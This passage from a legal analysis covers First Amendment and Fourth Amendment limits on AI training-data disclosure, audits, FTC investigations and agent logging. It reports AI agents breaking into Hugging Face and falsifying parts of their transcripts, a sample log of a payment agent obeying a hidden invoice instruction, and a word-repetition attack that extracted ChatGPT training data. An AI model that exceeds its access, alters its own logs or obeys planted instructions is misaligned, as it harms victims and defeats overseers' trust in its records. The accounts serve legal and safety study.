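Most of the appeal concerns whether the summaries are commercial speech. xAI argues that they propose no sale, that it has no economic reason to publish them, and that *Stolfi* was about reports to an agency. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that no company has an economic reason to publish a drug's side effects either, and that Oregon's agency puts the reports online. The first reply is convincing, since a disclosure law that required only what companies wanted to say would be pointless. The second is less convincing, because both Bernal and the judges in *Stolfi* thought the difference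 between reporting and publishing mattered.

xAI also compares AB 2013 to the hate-speech reports in *X Corp.*, and points to topics 2 and 9, which ask for purposes. California's supporters reply that nobody disputes why developers clean data. On this point the state seems to have the better argument, provided that it accepts short answers. "We removed duplicates to make training more efficient" takes no side in any public controversy. An official who demanded to know why a developer had removed certain political websites would be asking for something quite different.

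California's allies want the Ninth Circuit to apply more lenient scrutiny than Bernal did. They note in their brief that the Supreme Court cited *Zauderer* in *Moody* when it told lower courts to examine the disclosure rules in the Texas and Florida laws, and that those laws had nothing to do with deceptive advertising. The Knight Institute also asks for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and argues that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI unduly.

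On the burden, California also argues that xAI has never identified a particular secret it would have to publish. In its September reply, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect.

The safety groups' brief gives reasons for disclosure beyond consumer choice, including child protection. A 2023 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images in a prominent dataset, and a parent might want to avoid any product trained on it. But a summary helps that parent only if the developer names its datasets. The broad categories that OpenAI and xAI have posted would not reveal the problem, so this justification supports a law that requires more than developers currently disclose.

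At the argument on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest pressed the state on where its power to demand information ends. AB 2013 makes that question hard to answer because its list of topics is open-ended. If that worried the court, it could protect xAI from demands that go beyond the twelve listed topics and leave the rest of the duty in place. As of 28 November, Popular AI had found no ruling.

xAI brought its speech claim as an as-applied challenge, so a victory would directly protect only xAI. The reasoning would matter more to everyone else. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad First Amendment ruling could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A win on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. The publication's headline overstates the likely effect, and a spokesman for one of the groups supporting California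 told it that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low". But the choice of test would matter even if California won. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state needs evidence for each new disclosure law, and a company can more easily hold one up in court.

### The executive order

On 11 December 2025, less than three weeks before xAI sued, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Secretary to list the most burdensome ones within 90 days. The list was to include any laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, the same violation xAI alleged. States with laws on the list risked losing some federal broadband money.

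An executive order directs federal officials, but it cannot repeal a state statute or bind the Ninth Circuit on what the First Amendment requires. In practice, it leads government lawyers to support private suits. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the Justice Department's motion on 24 April 2026 to join another xAI case, in which the company accuses Colorado of compelling speech, among other violations.

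The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would spare developers from following fifty sets of rules, but a developer could challenge it under the First Amendment, as xAI has challenged California's law.

### A list of sources

Suppose a developer objects to naming its sources under duty (a) of the Sample Act.

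The state would probably lose under strict scrutiny. Helping people choose a chatbot is a sensible aim, but courts seldom call such an aim compelling, and the state could try voluntary labels first. A purely factual list would probably pass under *Zauderer*.

Under *Central Hudson* the result would depend on how much detail the state requires. A list of broad categories would burden developers very little, but may tell buyers too little to justify even that. A list of every web address would help copyright owners, but it would also show competitors where to find data. The safest rule is somewhere in between, such as requiring developers to name the main datasets and the largest scraped domains, as the European form does. Commercial buyers would give the state its best evidence that disclosure serves more than curiosity. A hospital needs to know about medical data, and a company that reuses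 a model's text may worry about copyright claims.

### A duty to say whether the data is biased

Now suppose the legislature adds a question to duty (a): is the data biased?

A developer can't determine from its records whether its training data is biased. It first needs a view of what unbiased data would look like, and for political or religious writing that view is itself an opinion. The Ninth Circuit would probably treat a requirement to disclose bias like the one in *X Corp.* and apply strict scrutiny. The requirement would also strengthen the weakest part of xAI's argument about inputs and outputs. Bernal could say that nothing in AB 2013 showed an intention to influence what models output, but a law that made developers disclose bias would make the state's concern explicit in its text.

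Legislators could get much of the same information by asking for counts. Developers could report what share of the scans came from patients under 40, for example, and a doctor could decide whether that share is a problem. This works best where people agree on what to count. Asking what share of the news articles were conservative would revive the argument, because someone has to decide which articles are conservative.

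Another version would require a developer to publish the results of any bias tests it has already run. These results are historical facts, and xAI already publishes some findings on political bias in its model cards. In practice, though, a developer can avoid embarrassment under this rule by running fewer tests.

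## Audits and inspections of training data

A developer that summarises its own training data can leave things out, and readers can rarely tell. In a copyright suit over AI training, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, a federal judge in California found it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only those nine. The plaintiffs could raise the point because the lawsuit gave them a right to records that Meta would not have posted online.

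Lawsuits are one of four ways outsiders examine training data. The constitutional limits depend mostly on whether the state is behind the request.

| Route | Who sees the data | Main constitutional limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by a regulator | Officials, usually under a duty of secrecy | The Fourth Amendment requires a chance to object first; the First Amendment bars retaliation and some demands for names |
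| Audit by an appointed third party | The auditor, who reports to the company, the state or both | The same limits if the state orders the audit; few if the company agrees to it |
| Court discovery | The opponent's lawyers and experts | A narrow First Amendment privilege |
| Probing by outside researchers without permission | The researchers, and often the public later | None on the researchers; the First Amendment limits the state's power to stop them |

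### Telling the regulator but not the public

Full Value Advisors was a hedge fund that bought stakes in companies and pressed their managers for changes. Federal law requires investment managers with at least $100 million in securities to report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter, and the SEC normally publishes the reports. The fund feared that publication would drive up the price of shares it was still buying. It could ask the SEC to keep its report secret, but only if it disclosed its holdings to the agency and explained its strategy and the harm publication would do. Full Value applied without those details, the SEC refused, and the fund went to court.

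In *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Judge Janice Rogers Brown of the D.C. Circuit considered a fund's objection to reporting information to the SEC separately from its objection to the SEC publishing that information. She found the objection to publication premature, because the SEC might still grant secrecy to a proper application, and the fund could return to court before anything became public. She rejected the objection to reporting. She wrote that compelled speech is most troubling when government makes people endorse a belief, as when schools force children to salute the flag, whereas here the Commission was the fund's only audience. She compared the filings to income tax returns and asked only whether they were a rational way to decide who deserved secrecy.

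Full Value also argued that the SEC was taking its property. Brown answered that a trade secret keeps its value when anyone who learns it must protect it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2011, as Stride (2011) reported in *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*.

A state that inspects training data and keeps its findings confidential could rely on both parts of this reasoning. But Brown drew partly on the special treatment that courts give securities regulation, and her opinion does not bind the Ninth Circuit. In *NetChoice* that court applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports, although California had asked those companies to predict harm to children, which is very different from asking a fund what it owns.

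### When secrecy is not enough

In 2021, California lost a Supreme Court case over its requirement that charities raising money in the state give the attorney general a tax form naming their largest donors, generally anyone who had given more than $5,000 that year. Officials promised to keep the forms private, but the office had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them on its website, and some donors to controversial groups had reason to fear threats.

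In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. The First Amendment protects people's freedom to join and support a cause together, and the Court has treated forced disclosure as a threat to that freedom since *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which a state court had ordered the civil-rights group to hand over its membership lists. Chief Justice John Roberts applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a disclosure rule to be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it, though not necessarily the least restrictive option. Only two other justices joined him in adopting that test, but three more agreed that the requirement failed it.

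Preventing charity fraud was a good enough reason to collect the forms, but California took them from tens of thousands of charities a year and hardly used them. The trial judge found no concrete case in which having a form before an investigation began had helped. The state could instead have asked a charity for its donors' names once it suspected wrongdoing.

An AI developer will usually struggle to show that this ruling protects it. A publisher that licenses its archive to xAI is selling a product, and few suppliers of training data would face threats if an official learned their names. A developer would have a stronger argument if its dataset contained the private messages of a political group, or interviews with people who had spoken on condition of anonymity. Still, the ruling is a warning to any state that plans to collect data before deciding how to use it.

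### A chance to object

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, and to show the records to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners accepted the duty to keep records but objected to the inspections, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four.

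The city erred by giving hotel owners no way to challenge a demand for the register without risking arrest. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an owner must have an opportunity for "precompliance review", in which a neutral decision-maker can consider the objection before any penalty. This places little burden on the government, because an officer can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, and a judge gets involved only if the owner objects. If the police fear that someone will alter the register in the meantime, they can guard it.

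The Court has relaxed these rules for closely regulated industries, where owners should expect inspections. Sotomayor counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. She declined to add hotels, which governments have licensed and inspected for centuries, so a state would have trouble persuading the Court to add AI development.

A company that objects to an agency's demand for information will often lose. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. A court will enforce the demand if the agency has authority over the subject, the wording is definite enough, and the information is reasonably relevant. A company also cannot refuse because its records would incriminate it, since the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers only individuals.

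### The FTC's questions to AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, already uses this power on AI developers. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

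These demands were mainly about safety, but an earlier one, sent to OpenAI in 2023, asked directly about training data. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC's questions included what data OpenAI had used to develop its language models, how far it had reviewed the contents, and how it kept personal information out. The FTC did not need an AI statute to ask them. A recipient can petition the agency to narrow or withdraw a demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court. Companies therefore have the review that the Los Angeles hotels lacked.

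State officials have similar powers over consumer protection. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states were investigating possible harm to OpenAI's users and that the company had been subpoenaed.

### Subpoenas that punish or frighten

New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a nonprofit that runs pregnancy centres and opposes abortion, for information that included its donors' identities. First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts considered the suit premature because no state judge had yet ordered the nonprofit to comply.

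The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 29 April 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the centre could go to federal court without waiting for a state court to compel it to comply, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, point out that issuing the subpoena was itself enough of an injury, since news of it would deter donors. The Court decided only that First Choice could sue, not whether the subpoena was lawful.

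A subpoena might deter donors to an embattled cause, but a company selling photographs to a chatbot maker has a commercial reason to carry on. *First Choice* would therefore help a developer most if an official had asked for something close to a membership list, such as the names of people who had privately helped the developer criticise the government.

A company can also claim that an investigation is punishment for its speech. To win, it has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was the reason. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog of conservative media, had published an article criticising Elon Musk and X. In May 2025 the FTC sent it a demand so broad that it amounted to an audit of the group's research. The FTC requested every study Media Matters had conducted on social-media advertising,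 with "all data sets and code" needed to replicate it (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

A trial judge blocked the demand that August, finding that the FTC had probably acted in retaliation. In October the appeals court refused, two to one, to lift the order. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker quotes the majority's remark that the demand did not specify "what, if any, law" the group might have violated. The FTC then settled, so the appeals court never gave a final ruling. Media Matters (2026) calls the result a "complete and total victory" and reports that the agency withdrew the demand and promised never to issue a similar one to the group.

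Judges in Washington had also blocked, on the same ground, investigations of Media Matters by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. Days before the FTC settlement, Media Matters argued that *First Choice* confirmed that a court may block a subpoena before the agency tries to enforce it, Dreid (2026) reported in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*.

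AI companies could try the same argument against the FTC, citing remarks by its chairman, Andrew Ferguson. *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, a Chinese report by 杨 that relays the *New York Post*, describes a September television interview in which Ferguson complained that AI companies were coming to Washington, stirring up panic and asking for rules that they could meet and their competitors could not. Lobbying for regulation is protected speech. But the investigation had begun before the interview, and more than a thousand OpenAI agents had already broken into another company's platform, which is an ordinary reason for a consumer agency to investigate.

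The same report says that the FTC is also investigating METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results. Compared with Anthropic, METR looks more like Media Matters, because its main product is published research. If the FTC asked for METR's unpublished data without naming a possible violation, METR would have a stronger retaliation claim than the companies it evaluates.

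### Auditors the state sends or licenses

Companies often agree to outside inspections as a condition of a settlement, which leaves them little ground to object to the inspections. Facebook agreed in 2019 to regular assessments of its privacy programme by an independent assessor after the FTC accused it of deceiving users.

The Constitution still applies when a state orders an audit and a private firm carries it out. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated private railways as agents of the government when they tested employees for drugs under federal rules. An accountant who examines training data because a statute requires it would likewise be a government agent, and the developer would need a chance to object.

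California has so far not ordered AI developers to undergo audits. Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a system for designating independent organisations that assess AI risks, and to write the criteria by January 2028. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or to undergo an audit. The law lets an auditor accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result.

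A companion law regulates the auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without joining a state registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives its report to the company, so this law also makes nothing public. An unregistered auditor might object that writing an audit report is speech. The drone photographer Michael Jones made a similar argument about maps and lost, and a court would probably see the registry as a rule about a profession. The registry would be harder to defend if officials used it against a researcher who tests chatbots uninvited. But SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks, on behalf of a third party, the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and a researcher's experiments rarely do that.

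### The Colorado case ends without a ruling

Colorado went further in 2024 with its AI Act, which covered systems used for important decisions such as hiring and lending. It required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, manage risks and carry out impact assessments. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI claimed developing a model is an "expressive act", an argument it had left out of its California case. xAI cited *Moody* and said that Colorado would force it to alter its training data and system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

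No judge has decided whether that is right. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side, and the parties then asked for a pause. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered Colorado's attorney general not to start enforcing the law or open an investigation under it. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any replacement law and lasts until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) stresses that the pause was not a decision on the merits. The court expected legislators to replace the statute anyway.

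They did so within weeks, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law drops the impact assessments. Developers must instead describe the categories of training data, as far as they know them, to the businesses that use their systems, and keep compliance records for three years. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

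The court's order sets the deadline for xAI's request at 28 days after the state adopts final rules, though the firm expected xAI to file by 11 June. The docket listed no request by mid-November. Colorado's attorney general therefore still can't open an investigation under either law.

Colorado's retreat from impact assessments makes the duty to describe training data easier to defend. An impact assessment requires a company to predict discrimination, much as California's reports required predictions about children. A description of training data given to a business customer is factual and accompanies a product the customer is using. It reaches fewer people than a web page, and they have a stronger reason to want it.

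### What lawsuits have uncovered

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, has revealed far more about training data than any published summary. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, it showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In a similar suit against Meta, internal messages showed employees discussing their use of LibGen, a pirate library.

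In the lawsuit that the *New York Times* and other newspapers brought against OpenAI, the company let their lawyers and experts search its training data on machines it controlled. In November 2024, after the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours on the search, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their work.

The First Amendment does little to obstruct discovery. It can limit a discovery order, which is state action, and in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) it protected the NAACP from having to hand over its membership lists. But *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) makes it hard for a developer to refuse discovery by calling its choice of data editorial. In that case, a Vietnam veteran sued for libel over a *60 Minutes* report, and the Supreme Court let him ask its producer why he had believed some sources and not others. By the same reasoning, xAI will have trouble refusing to explain its data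 filters in a copyright suit.

Judges can also limit who sees what discovery produces. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery, because the paper had obtained the information only through the court's process. AI companies routinely get such orders, so the public learns mainly what the parties quote in open filings. Discovery is available only to people with a legal claim, and a settlement usually ends it.

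### Auditors nobody invited

Outside researchers can learn something about training data without access to a company's files. In 2023 a team that included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and began to reproduce text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. For about $200, the team extracted more than 10,000 passages that matched text on the web word for word. They reported the problem to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

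A right to gather data helps these auditors. If a state made it a crime to question a chatbot in order to expose its sources, they could cite the recording cases to challenge the law. Judge Bates's reasoning in *Sandvig* protects tests of online services more directly. Judge Breyer's dismissal of X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows how California law can protect researchers from a company's lawsuit.

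If xAI persuades a court that the First Amendment protects copying websites to build Grok, a researcher can cite that ruling to challenge a law against copying Grok's answers to study the model. The researcher would often have the stronger claim because they would have findings to publish.

The right to gather data applies only against the state, so OpenAI can still close an account that breaks its terms. Researchers also can't extract all of a model's training data. The method that worked on ChatGPT recovered only what the model had memorised, so the absence of a book from its answers doesn't show that the developer never used it.

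### A confidential audit under duty (b)

Duty (b) of the Sample Act requires a developer to let a state auditor examine samples of its data in confidence. It seems the least vulnerable of the four duties to a First Amendment challenge. The developer writes nothing, offers no opinion and communicates only with the auditor, so *Full Value* applies more easily here than it did to the hedge fund, which had to fill in forms. *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* pose less of a risk to this duty because both concerned reports that companies had to write.

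An auditor can even ask whether the data is biased, a question the state could not safely put to the developer, because any finding of bias would be the auditor's opinion. The developer's best reply is that routine inspection of its choices will make it timid. Courts would take that argument seriously if the state inspected a newspaper's unpublished drafts every year. *Herbert* would not justify those inspections, because it involved one plaintiff with a specific claim. How much the argument helps an AI company depends on whether judges come to see a training set as editorial work.

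The Fourth Amendment is the more immediate problem because the Act does not specify what happens when a developer refuses a demand. The legislature should let developers object before a judge without first risking a fine. It should also require each demand to identify the datasets and the purpose, which would satisfy *Morton Salt*.

Limiting an audit to samples is a poor way to find rare material. The Stanford researchers who found child abuse images in a public dataset identified 3,226 suspected cases among about 5.85 billion entries, or roughly one in 1.8 million. A random sample of a million entries would have had about a 58 per cent chance of containing none. The researchers relied on software, including tools that compare pictures with databases of known abuse images. A state could let its auditor run such software over all the data on the developer's own machines. This would cover more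 data than sampling but reveal less of it, because a person would look only at the matches and no copy would leave the developer's premises.

### Publishing what the auditor finds

If the legislature amended duty (b) so that the state published the auditor's findings, the speech would be the state's own, and the First Amendment does not stop government from expressing a view. The Supreme Court suggested this approach in *Riley*, the case about fundraisers.

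That advantage disappears if the Act makes the developer post the report on its own website. The company would then have to publish someone else's opinion of its product, and a finding that its news sources lean left would bring the requirement close to the one in *X Corp.* and to strict scrutiny.

Publishing an audit's findings also reopens the trade-secret claim. Brown's answer to Full Value depended on the SEC keeping the firm's holdings confidential, and she did not decide the question of publication. An auditor who publicly names an unusual source of legal documents may destroy whatever value its secrecy had. The state can reduce this risk by showing the developer a draft and giving it time to go to court before publication, as Full Value could have done if the SEC had planned to release its holdings.

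In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a regulator may criticise a group's views but may not use her power over other businesses to punish the group for them. A state that published an audit report finding political bias and then told its agencies to drop the product would invite comparison with that case.

A narrower version would avoid most of these problems by having the auditor publish only whether the summary the developer posted under duty (a) matches the data. The auditor would expose few secrets and take no side on politics, but Meta's opponents would have learned from such a finding whether nine magazines was the right number.

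## Mandatory logging of AI agents

An audit of training data can show what went into a model, but not what an agent built on that model did on a given day. To learn that, an investigator needs a log kept while the agent worked.

According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, such logs usually contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. A tool call is a step in which the model operates other software, for example to open a web page or send a payment. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices, and $8,000 goes to a fraudster. The log might look like this:

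| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Instruction from an employee to pay the week's invoices |
| 09:02:15 | Tool call: open a supplier's invoice |
| 09:02:16 | Text read: the invoice, with a hidden line giving new bank details |
| 09:02:24 | Tool call: send $8,000 to the new account |
| 09:02:26 | Output: a message to the employee that the invoices are paid |

The investigator can see from the third entry that a fraudster planted the bank details and the agent followed them. Without the text of the invoice, the investigator could equally blame the employee or the model. Logs are therefore most useful when they include content, but that content also makes them intrusive.

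Even a full log can miss misunderstandings between people. For example, an employee may assume that a manager will approve each payment, while the manager assumes the opposite. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from such misunderstandings, and that ordinary logs don't capture them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. A logging law should therefore make companies store logs where the agent can't alter them. Such a law would matter most for a company that, unlike OpenAI,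 had kept no transcripts or refused to show them to outsiders.

### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act contains detailed logging rules that don't apply yet. Article 12 of the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot dangerous situations and monitor how the system is working. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

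Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) puts the same duty on organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

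In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all three duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation did not reword the three articles, but it directs the European Commission to specify where existing product rules protect people well enough that some duties can be limited. These could include the duties in Articles 12 and 19, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain the data and documents the office needs to check compliance.

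Logging duties depend on what a system is for, not on whether it is an agent. An agent that screens job applicants will need logs, but one that books holidays usually won't. According to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a provider must give the authorities access to its logs during an inquiry.

The United States appears to have no general federal or state law that requires companies to log what AI agents do, though some narrower rules require related records. Federal securities rules require brokers to keep their business communications for three years, which would probably include emails that an agent sends to clients. Since October 2025, California regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring and promotion systems for four years. The state's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how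 often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. Colorado requires compliance records but not a record of every action an agent takes.

### Is a private record compelled speech?

A developer objecting to duty (c) of the Sample Act, which requires it to keep agent logs for six months, could begin by citing the recording cases. The Ninth Circuit held in *Wasden* that recording is expression, so the developer could argue that an order to make a recording is an order to speak.

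The compelled-speech cases concern people whom the government forced to tell something to donors, patients or an agency. A company that keeps a log on its own server discloses nothing until someone opens it. *Wasden* also helps a company challenging a logging mandate less than it seems to, because Judge Christen later doubted that a shop's security footage counts as expression if the owner regularly deletes it. An automatic log that the company deletes after six months is much like that footage.

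Nor does the developer have to express a view, since software simply copies the instructions, tool calls and replies. That would change if the state made the company explain in the log why the agent had acted, or flag conversations that contained misinformation. A court would then have reason to compare the duty with the hate-speech reports in *X Corp.*

Businesses have seldom challenged record-keeping requirements on speech grounds. In *Sorrell*, no one challenged the pharmacies' duty to keep prescription records, and in *Patel*, the Los Angeles hotel owners accepted that they had to keep a guest register.

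### The bankers' case

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to help catch tax evaders and other criminals, partly because some large banks had stopped routinely photographing cheques. Under the Act and its regulations, banks had to record who their customers were, copy most cheques over $100 and keep most of these records for five years. They also had to report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government.

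Bankers, depositors and the ACLU sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled for the government by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that keeping a record is not a search, because officials could see it only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. He added that the banks were parties to the transactions they recorded. He gave little weight to their complaint about cost. Bank of America had spent $392,000 on the copying in 1971, against a yearly profit of more than $178 million.

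The decision is good authority for a state that wants to require companies to keep agent logs, but it settles little about free speech. Some plaintiffs had invoked free speech as well as freedom of association, but on record-keeping Rehnquist addressed only one First Amendment argument, the ACLU's claim that officials would use its bank records to identify its members. He called this premature because nobody had asked for the records (opinion on FindLaw). He left open whether the ACLU could resist a subpoena and whether it had a right to notice before the bank complied with one. He did not consider whether making a bank keep records is compelled speech, and the Court did not decide *Zauderer* until eleven years later.

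Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the majority was calling claims premature "until such time as they can be deemed too late". He was soon proved right when the Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in the cheques and other records his bank kept under the Act. The Court retreated a little in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it generally required a warrant for phone-location records covering a week or more, even though a phone company held them.

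### What a log reveals about its user

Users have much more at stake than the company. An agent's log might contain a draft resignation letter, a question about a miscarriage, and every article the agent read to answer it. Dissenting in the bankers' case, Justice William Douglas warned that records of what people buy in bookshops would be as useful to investigators as their cheque records. He also imagined a law requiring phone companies to record every call and give officials the recordings on request, and thought the Court would strike it down without hesitation.

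Agent logs resemble phone calls in that they contain people's actual words. But a phone company only carries a conversation, while an AI company's software writes one side of it. A state could therefore argue, as Rehnquist did about banks and cheques, that the company is recording its own dealings.

Several lines of cases protect anonymity. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected her choice to remain anonymous. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court held that the post office could not make people return a card before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because many would be afraid to ask for it.

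Lower courts have extended similar protection to records of reading. Police in Colorado found a drug laboratory and two books on making drugs, and wanted a bookshop's sales records to link a suspect to them. *Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton* (2002) barred the search. The Colorado Supreme Court relied on the state constitution, which it read as more protective than the First Amendment. It required officials to show a compelling need at a hearing before searching an innocent bookshop's records. In 2010, a federal judge in Seattle stopped North Carolina's tax department from obtaining the names of Amazon customers together with the titles they had bought. The department didn't need to know what anyone was reading to collect tax.

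In all these cases the government demanded a name on a leaflet, a signed card or a sales record. A user who objects only to six months of storage has a weaker claim. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people who knew that the Army was collecting information about political activists could not sue merely because the knowledge made them more cautious. Rehnquist thought the threat from records in a bank's hands was more remote still. The user's claim would be much stronger if the Act made everyone prove their identity before using an agent, because that would end anonymous use directly. An account number in the log would usually be enough for investigators, and the company could match it to a person if a court ordered it to.

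### The chats OpenAI had to keep

Users tested some of these arguments in 2025, in the copyright suit by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI. The publishers discovered that OpenAI was erasing some ChatGPT conversations, usually within 30 days after users deleted them. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business customers. It did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI stored none of their data.

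Wang wanted to know whether the deleted chats differed from the ones OpenAI had kept. In June, Judge Sidney Stein left her order to preserve user data in place. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users deleted chats because they had been infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user without a lawyer, asked to join the case to challenge the order. Hunt claimed a constitutional privacy interest and accused the court of creating a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang answered that the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency, and that she had ordered OpenAI only to store the chats, not disclose them. Any harm to Hunt depended on later events that might not happen. Rehnquist had answered the ACLU in much the same way in 1974.

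Hunt predicted that an order to hand chats over would come next. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats, but these came from an older set, dated December 2022 to November 2024. The publishers had first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The company removed identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the chats. Wang concluded that OpenAI had not shown any remaining risk to privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). In a brief, OpenAI (2025) complained that she had called users' privacy concerns "sincere" and then minimised them. Stein upheld her rulings in January 2026, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March, Wang ordered the company to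 produce 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to keep newly deleted chats. The two sides had agreed to end that duty in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to hold what it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

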